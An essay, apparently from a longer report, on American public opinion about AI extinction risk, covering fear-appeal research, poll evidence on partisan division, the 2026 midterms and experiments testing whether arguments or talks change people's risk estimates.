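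A harder objection is that the extinction claim seems to justify violence. If a few executives are about to kill everyone, stopping them by force looks like self-defence. But even someone certain of the premise would not be justified in using violence, because killing an executive would not stop the research. The company would appoint a successor, its rivals would carry on, and politicians would have a reason to shun anyone who called for a pause.

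None of this shows whether the extinction claim is true, but it is relevant to how people talk about it. Saying that a technology could kill everyone is different from describing particular people as murderers, and some people who reject the claim also use the second kind of language. Cal Newport, for example, rejects it but gave his essay a title accusing Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people.

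### What people do when they are afraid

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. The most influential theory of what happens when someone hears such a warning is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

1. The listener judges the threat. How bad would it be, and how likely is it to happen to me? If the threat seems trivial or remote, the listener ignores the message and the process ends there.
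2. If the threat seems serious, the listener becomes afraid and judges efficacy. Is there a response that works, and could I carry it out?
3. If both answers are yes, the listener tries to control the danger, by getting a vaccination, for example, or giving up smoking.
4. If either answer is no, the listener tries to control the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it.

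Radon, an invisible gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, is a good subject for a fear appeal because the danger is serious and homeowners can act on it. A cheap kit detects the gas, and a builder can install a fan to vent it. Without the kit and the fan, a homeowner who received a leaflet about radon could only worry or throw the leaflet away.

The evidence supports part of the model. Witte and Mike Allen pooled the existing studies in 2000 and found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with a strong message about efficacy, and produced the most defensive reactions when they did not. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a larger analysis in 2015, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals had a modest average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 for messages that told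 people what they could do, which means a typical recipient ended up more persuaded than about 67% of the comparison group. For messages without such advice, the effect was 0.21 and the equivalent figure about 58%. The team found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

A much stricter analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues in 2013 had found a less encouraging result. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour, and six studies qualified. In those studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two analyses may be compatible, because Tannenbaum's also counted attitudes and intentions. A frightening message without advice may change those but have little effect on behaviour.

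This suggests that a warning about AI could persuade some people without changing how they live if it gives them nothing to do. That fits the polls, in which many voters expect extinction but hardly any make AI a priority. It also supports Forlini's complaint that Coxon had given the public nothing to do. The despair and denial that Witte's model predicts are less certain. Some people who call the extinction claim preposterous may be controlling their fear, but many have heard the argument and found it weak, and the model gives an observer no way to tell the two groups apart.

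The studies behind the model mostly concern smoking, sunburn, sexual health and similar matters, where people can protect themselves through their own actions, which isn't possible with a superintelligence. MIRI proposes a worldwide halt, so a listener has to believe both that a halt would work and that her own letter, vote or donation would help bring it about. She can easily write the letter but has good reason to doubt that it will make a difference. Campaigners can make the action easier or show that many other people are taking it, and the second is probably more important for a threat that no one can deal with alone. Tannenbaum's team also found that fear appeals worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, so a warning about AI may be more likely to get someone to sign a petition than to keep them campaigning for years.

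## Is belief in AI risk splitting along party lines?

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. In new figures that YouGov published in September 2026, it was 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Conservatives had been more concerned by 3 points, and liberals were now more concerned by 17. This polarisation came almost entirely from the 19-point rise among liberals.

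The rise among liberals is too large to be sampling error, which would rarely produce a change of more than about 8 points even if each poll had included only 300 liberals. The timing of the rise is less clear, because YouGov's earlier figures date from April 2023. Jacob Coxon's warning may have added to the gap between the parties, but a smaller gap existed before it. In February 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

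### Polls that seemed to show agreement

The best-known evidence against a partisan split comes from Pew. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. But the parties had been moving in opposite directions since 2023, when the figures were 59% for Republicans and 46% for Democrats. The gap between them swung by 14 points in two years, slightly faster than in YouGov's figures, while the national average barely moved. Pew Research Center's article on its June 2026 survey breaks the answers down by age and not by party, so it doesn't show whether the parties have kept moving.

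The Clearer Thinking study of October 2025 found no link between politics and overall concern about AI. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. concluded that concern had "not been politicized. Yet." Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination, and the study reported no link between politics and the other 14 worries, including superintelligence. However, it reported only correlations above 0.15. If a third of people are liberal, a third moderate and a third conservative, with moderates halfway between the others, YouGov's 17-point gap amounts to a correlation of about 0.14, so a gap that large could have gone unreported.

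Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a poll from late 2025 in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. It calls the parties "of one mind" on strict government regulation, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported. It adds that party made no significant difference after the analysts controlled for ideology, age, income and other traits. But most Democrats are liberal and most Republicans are conservative, so controlling for ideology also removes much of the effect of party.

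Several polls from 2026 found wider gaps. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A poll of voters reported by The Greek Courier (2026) found that Republicans were evenly split between positive and negative views of AI, while 56% of Democrats had negative views and 20% had positive ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) found a small partisan gap on one question and a large one on another.

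| Source | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Cobb County Courier | Late 2025 | AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| YouGov | February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
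| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The Greek Courier | February–March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | 23 |
| YouGov | September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The dates don't explain the differences between the polls. In February and March, voters in the Greek Courier's poll divided by 23 points, but Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country in the same months and found a gap of only 7. The wording probably matters more. People may answer a question about regulation with their general opinion of government. "Very serious" counts only people with strong feelings, and Democrats and Republicans may differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. YouGov compared liberals with conservatives, who tend to be further apart than Democrats and Republicans because both parties include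 moderates. Its 17-point gap would probably be smaller between the parties.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people have no time to study most issues, so they look to the positions of politicians they trust, which political scientists call party cues. In a 2003 experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students judged a welfare plan mainly by which party they were told backed it, but believed they had judged it on its merits. The theory of party cues predicts that the public won't divide by party over AI risk until party leaders take opposite sides, and that the voters who follow politics most closely will then divide first.

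Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers a different account, which he calls cultural cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. People therefore have a reason to interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group, and those who are better at reasoning are better at doing this. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that people with opposing values disagreed most about climate change when they scored highest on science and numeracy. In an earlier experiment by his research group on nanotechnology, which few people then knew much about, participants divided by their values only if they had read a balanced account of its risks and benefits. If opinion about AI works the same way, explaining the risk to more people will divide them further.

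The two accounts are hard to separate, because party leaders also tell people which opinion their group holds. Researchers are still arguing about this over vaccines, on which American partisans grew much further apart during the 2010s. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment designed to compare two possible explanations, cues and partisan differences in how people process information.

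Climate change is the usual example given to warn AI campaigners that their issue could become partisan. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. As with AI, most of the change came from the party that became more worried. Bipartisan gestures didn't prevent the split, including a 2008 television advertisement in which the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich together called for action on climate change. The alarm that both Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders expressed at Coxon's warning is therefore weak evidence that AI will stay out of party politics.

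The comparison with climate change has limits. Climate scientists largely agreed about the basic facts as the parties divided over the issue, whereas AI experts disagree widely about extinction, so neither party's voters are rejecting an expert consensus. Fossil fuel companies also had a natural ally in one party, while voters in both parties distrust AI companies. More than half of Republicans already want more regulation of AI, and a carbon tax would have been unlikely to start with that much Republican support.

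In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed state legislators. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. Early AI bills often attracted both parties because sponsors could choose an uncontroversial policy area and call on academics whom both sides trusted. This became harder as lobbying grew more organised and AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had positions. The survey is the weaker evidence, since only 129 of 7,355 legislative offices replied.

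The public's worries about technology show how such ties could form. In YouGov's February survey, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans about its effect on discrimination. Republicans were more concerned about its effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Extinction isn't associated with either party in the way that discrimination and rivalry with China are. But the usual proposals for preventing it, such as a government-imposed halt or licences for developers, raise an old argument about how much power government should have.

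### Are voters following their leaders?

Donald Trump's administration has promoted AI and opposed state laws that restrict it. If voters were simply following party leaders, Republicans should have become less worried about AI and Democrats more hostile to it. Some evidence fits this prediction. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) linked the new partisan gap in views of AI companies to the administration's support for the industry.

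Other evidence doesn't fit the theory. Anthropic angered the administration by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, yet Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of its reputation differed by only 1 point, perhaps because few voters had heard of the dispute. Data centres are harder to explain, because Trump has championed them loudly. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans who opposed new ones in their area rose from 39% to 54% between early spring and early summer 2026. Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%, so the gap narrowed slightly. Voters may care more about their electricity bills than about Trump's support for data centres.

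Naming politicians does divide people. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump, 73% of Democrats said better and 68% of Republicans said worse, although majorities of both parties wanted more regulation. But 22% of each party said there would have been no difference, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. This suggests that opinions about AI were less fixed than opinions about immigration, at least at the time of the survey.

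Liberals also have a defensible reason to worry more. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on whether governments control it, and Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Liberals who think the government has become less competent or less willing to restrain AI companies should raise their estimate of the danger, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed. If this is what happened, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. Cue-taking would have much the same effect if that president promoted AI, so a change of president alone wouldn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether liberals have also become more worried about nuclear war and pandemics since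 2023, because a general rise would suggest that the cause is their mood rather than AI.

### What experiments have found

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The pessimistic statement, which warned of lost jobs, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

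The statements brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic one had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who started out negative. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment had suggested the reverse would happen. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest that these results may help explain why politicians had avoided the subject, since parties look for issues that divide voters and bring out supporters.

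Their experiment attributed its statements to fictitious politicians with no party, so it could not test the effect of party cues. The statements also concerned jobs rather than extinction. A direct test would show people the same warning about extinction and attribute it at random to Cruz, to Sanders or to nobody. If Republicans believed the warning much more when it came from Cruz than from Sanders, campaigners would know that the choice of messenger could polarise the issue.

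In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered an experiment that comes a little closer. Participants think about either their economic group or their cultural group, then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The plan was to finish by November 2026 with 600 to 800 people, a sample large enough to detect only fairly large differences in how the two kinds of group respond. The experiment asks about policies on issues including retraining and discrimination, but not extinction.

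*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit this.

### The divisions inside each party

Republicans disagree with one another about AI at least as visibly as they disagree with Democrats. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) call this a gift to industry lobbyists and complain that few leaders in either party have taken a strong stand. Two Republicans in Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte and Senator Marsha Blackburn, have worked on competing plans for a national law. According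 to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that opposes overriding state laws, Obernolte is close to the industry, while Blackburn has proposed a large bill.

Republican voters mostly favour more regulation of AI. In Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), Trump's voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris's but still wary of letting the industry develop without safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that these voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, described in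 Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before release.

Democrats are also divided between politicians who want strict limits on AI and those who worry about driving away an industry based largely in California. In 2024 the state's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

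### AI in the 2026 elections

The campaign groups that spent money on AI in the 2026 elections tried to win over both parties. Leading the Future, an industry-backed fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposed candidates who wanted strict state laws, and its first named target was Alex Bores, a Democratic legislator in New York. On the other side, a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one founded Public First Action (no relation to the London pollster), and Anthropic gave it $20 million. Both groups set up separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. The industry and the people who want to restrain it both have good reason to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, since they are likely to need votes from whichever party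 wins.

Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In an NBC News poll that The Washington Times reported in March, 33% of voters said both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups well. A group's wins are a poor measure of its influence, because it may have backed candidates who were going to win anyway, and groups that backed more Democrats had an advantage in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale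 noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

### Doomers, accelerationists and critics of present harms

People who follow AI closely also divide into camps that don't match the parties. Accelerationists want to build advanced AI as fast as possible and regard doomers as a danger to progress. Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder". A third camp objects to the attention both give superintelligence. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that hypothetical risks were distracting people from harms AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

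Accelerationists have allies in the Trump administration, and critics of AI's present harms are mostly on the left, but people who fear extinction from AI include both Bernie Sanders and some conservative Republicans. A left-wing critic of AI companies may therefore agree with accelerationists that talk of extinction is nonsense, and with doomers that the companies need restraining.

There is little sign of these camps among the public. Hardly anyone takes the accelerationist side. In Annenberg's summer survey, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, and few Americans in the Associated Press poll thought AI was developing too slowly. Most people also don't seem to choose between present and future harms. In the Clearer Thinking study, three-quarters of participants had an average score above "somewhat concerned" across all 16 worries, which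 ranged from scams to superintelligence. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between human misuse of AI and AI acting on its own, but someone who picks one may be worried about both.

The camps are competing for research grants, press coverage and senators' time, which most people never have to allocate. A voter can be angry about her electricity bill and also afraid of superintelligence. She might have to choose between such concerns if the two parties adopted different ones, for instance if Democrats campaigned on discrimination and data centres while Republicans campaigned on child safety and China.

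## Do arguments change people's minds about AI risk?

People who read a warning about catastrophic AI usually become a little more worried, at least for the next few minutes. The change is often so small that a few objections can reverse it. Longer forms of persuasion seem to have a larger effect, but most of the evidence comes from studies with no comparison group.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

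People concerned about AI's present harms often complain that talk of extinction distracts from problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If this distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about AI's present harms.

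In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading headlines about AI changes people's views of its risks. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't pick the best-looking comparison afterwards. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

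The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the February 2024 experiment and 0.25 in the June one, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, which might detect small changes of opinion better, ratings rose by 0.31 points in June, which could easily have been due to chance.

Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In February, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points out of 5. The best evidence for distraction comes from the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in May, enough that one or two would normally pass the usual 5% significance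 test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly failed the test. In June, with 4,800 people, the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as May's is hard to reconcile with the June result.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post by someone who takes the extinction claim seriously, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It notes that Hoes was hardly biased in favour of the extinction claim, which she had called "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. But the experiments tested only whether readers' concern shifts. Readers can worry about two things at once, but front pages and legislative hearings are limited, so extinction could crowd out other subjects there without making any reader care less about bias. Hoes put the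 finding more carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not necessarily make people less alert to present ones.

Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but, oddly, rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps they were reluctant to give a high impact score to something they didn't think would happen, or had scored bias and job losses so high that the scale left little room above them.

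### One short argument, with and without objections

AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace's survey of AI researchers, tested whether reading an argument changes people's estimates of AI risk. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of 11 short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. The arguments appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and one of them closely resembles MIRI's.

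In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by "about 1.3%". This probably means percentage points, which would take the average from 24% to about 25%, but AI Impacts doesn't specify. The direction of the change is also uncertain, because if people were changing their answers at random, a split at least as uneven as the one observed (about 100 up and 75 down) would occur about 7% of the time.

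An earlier AI Impacts poll of about 40 people had the opposite result. In it, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, for example that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. Of those polled, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. It did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, and the poll was tiny, but a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be luck. This is a problem for anyone who relies on experiments with one-sided texts, because outside an experiment people usually hear the other side too. A reader suggested that future polls follow each counterargument with a reply, to see whether the original argument regains its effect.

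The answer format also mattered. People who chose from buttons gave much lower starting estimates than people who used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. People with a slider changed their answers more often, both up and down, but some of these people may not have changed their minds, because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

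One of the 11 arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Ratings like these are a poor guide to whether an argument has persuaded anyone, which is also a reason to be cautious about campaigns' message tests.

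The least effective argument was that experts are worried and give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. Half of the participants had initially put the risk at 11% or more, so the experts' figure may have reassured many of them.

### An evening at Harvard

At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. Soares then took questions. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

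The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so this was the smallest rise possible. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so 70% is not their forecast of what will happen.

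The people who said they had known least beforehand moved the most:

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might have decided she had known very little before it, and that alone would produce some of this pattern.

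The audience was also unusually concerned about AI risk. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk like this are probably easier to persuade than people who would never have come, and the study can't show how the talk would have affected the others. About 180 people attended, and 40 of the 129 who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second. If those 40 were bored or unconvinced, the results from the remaining 89 would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

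Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of the average rise of about six points came from Soares's argument. If a similar audience had raised its estimates by four points after a talk about AI in medicine, his argument would account for only about two points of the rise.

Kestin's objections did not reverse the effect, whereas the printed objections in AI Impacts' first poll seem to have done so. This may be because Soares was there to answer Kestin's.

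### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

Some critics think that warnings about AI are persuasive because they use verbs like "thinks" and "decides", and that people would fear a machine less if it were described as software. Emily Bender has similarly objected to calling a chatbot's mistakes "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the software perceives things.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changed the views of 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that chooses what Netflix or Amazon shows you. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Everyone answered questions before and after,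 about topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

The human-sounding language made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But the participants read for less than an hour, and years of hearing about machines that think might have a larger effect.

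A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society. They also had less faith in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, and the second set may simply have been more likely to produce gloomier answers. The results were inconclusive for the question closest to the extinction claim, which was whether humans could lose control of AI. The articles lowered people's general opinion of AI, but there is no clear evidence that they convinced people of the specific danger.

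*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that images of menacing robots from films had no effect on support for AI. Support was only about four percentage points lower among people who read a sentence about AI's dangers than among people who read one about its benefits.

### Short texts and long ones

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos. Average estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rose after all seven, and rose most after an essay in *Time* in which Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of AI development. Longer articles tended to raise estimates more, though there were exceptions.

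Scott Alexander ran a larger experiment on readers of his blog, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He used date of birth to assign more than 3,000 people to read either one of four long essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay about whether the universe is a simulation. The AI risk essays raised concern more than the unrelated essay did, but he could not detect a difference in effect among the four.

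| Study | What people read or heard | Comparison group | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | Read no headlines | +0.25 to +0.28 on a 5-point scale |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Read about AI and music | +1.3 percentage points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | None | +4 to +11 percentage points |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour of talk and discussion | None | +6 percentage points |
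| Alexander | One long essay | Read an unrelated essay | +0.5 on a 10-point scale |

The AI Impacts figure is the change from before to after, without subtracting any change among the people who read about music. The two largest changes in probability come from the studies without a comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to length. Asking people directly whether their views have changed produces even larger numbers. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading.

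Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. In AI Impacts' main poll, if the 20% of participants whose answers rose went up by 14 points each, and the 15% whose answers fell went down by 10, the average would rise by only 1.3 points, even though 35% of participants had changed their minds substantially.

Another likely reason for the small effects is that most people have already heard that AI might kill everyone, and an experiment can measure only what a text adds to what they have heard. This would also explain why the newcomers at Harvard changed their views most, and why the four passages that Field gave to AI experts had no clear effect, even though one was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Forecasters who argued about the risk for eight weeks ended up nearly as far apart as they began.

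Readers of a short text also can't ask questions, as people at a talk can. One reader doubts that machines can have goals, another thinks someone will switch the machine off, and a single paragraph is unlikely to satisfy both.

An experiment on two topics other than AI risk suggests that taking part can matter more than length. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one version, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day. In the other, which was about science funding, cuts to the training of specialist doctors left them waiting 14 months for an appointment. Compared with people who read a story by an expert, those who wrote one felt the problem was closer to their own lives, by 0.38 standard deviations for satellites and 0.36 for science funding.

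Their opinions about policy did not always change too. The writers' support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher than the readers', which means a typical writer was more supportive than about 71% of the readers. For science funding, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, or about 56%. On that subject, nearly all the effect came from people who had known little about it. The Harvard survey also gave evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade, but this evidence is better because Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned people at random.

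Many people who think AI will probably cause extinction don't treat it as a priority. If that is because the danger seems remote, the experiment's writing exercise might help by making it feel closer. But the science funding result shows that people can come to feel closer to a problem without wanting much more done about it. The exercise would also be hard to adapt to extinction, because participants couldn't describe their daily lives after it.

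### How long does a change last?

Most of these studies ended within minutes of the reading. Alexander, the exception, asked his readers the same questions again a month later, and about two-thirds of the effect remained. Average concern had risen by about 0.5 points out of 10, then fallen by about 0.2.

This is encouraging for people who write essays, but the sample was unusual. These readers liked Alexander enough to read his blog, and about 60% of them already knew the debate at least fairly well. One commenter wondered whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the study. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 1,280 did not take the second. If people who had lost interest in AI risk were less likely to return, the effect would seem to last longer than it did.

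In their detailed answers from 2016, these readers rated it fairly likely, even before reading the essays, that a superintelligence would turn hostile (6.4 out of 10) and that it would then defeat humanity (6.8). The essays raised those scores to 6.8 and 7.1. The readers were less sure that anyone would build human-level AI before 2100, which they rated 5.7 before the essays and 5.9 after. Ten years of progress in AI have probably raised that score more than any essay could.

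Another commenter found four people in the data who gave the maximum score to the claims that human-level AI will arrive this century, be hostile and win, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

Research on conspiracy theories shows that a change of belief can last longer than a month. Nieman Lab reported that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to discuss with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot responded to each person's reasons, and belief fell by about 20% on average. This drop had not worn off after two months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), and belief fell by only 1% among people who had talked to the chatbot about something neutral. These results may not carry over to AI risk, because the chatbot could point to established facts about past events, while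 the extinction claim is a prediction that experts dispute.

### Can a warning backfire?

None of these studies found that warnings presented without objections made people less worried on average. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on automation, the pessimistic statement also brought people's views closer together, whereas a backlash would have driven them apart. Some people lowered their estimates in every study that reported individual changes, including six of the 89 people at Harvard. But people's answers vary from one time to the next anyway, so a lower second answer may not be a reaction against the argument.

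Experiments are poorly suited to finding a backlash because they pay or persuade people to read to the end. One of Alexander's readers stopped reading an essay when, in her words, "you told me what I was thinking, and you got it wrong". The essay had assumed she would expect a superintelligent machine to realise that making paperclips was a stupid goal. She was reading as a favour to a blogger she liked, and someone who found the essay by chance would probably have stopped sooner. A backlash might also come from repetition or from hearing the warning from a disliked politician, and these studies included neither.

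According to Trippenbach and colleagues, there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings such as the 2023 statement have increased public interest in regulating AI. This suggests that a higher score on a survey may not lead to anything else, but it isn't evidence of a backlash.

### What a better study would need

A better study would be run by researchers with no stake in the argument. They would randomly assign people to read one of four texts: an argument for the extinction claim, the same argument with objections, the argument with objections and replies, or an unrelated text of the same length. They would record how familiar people were with the subject before reading, and use one answer format throughout. A month or more later, they would ask for people's estimates again, which political issues mattered most to them, and whether they had done anything about AI, such as writing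 to a politician.

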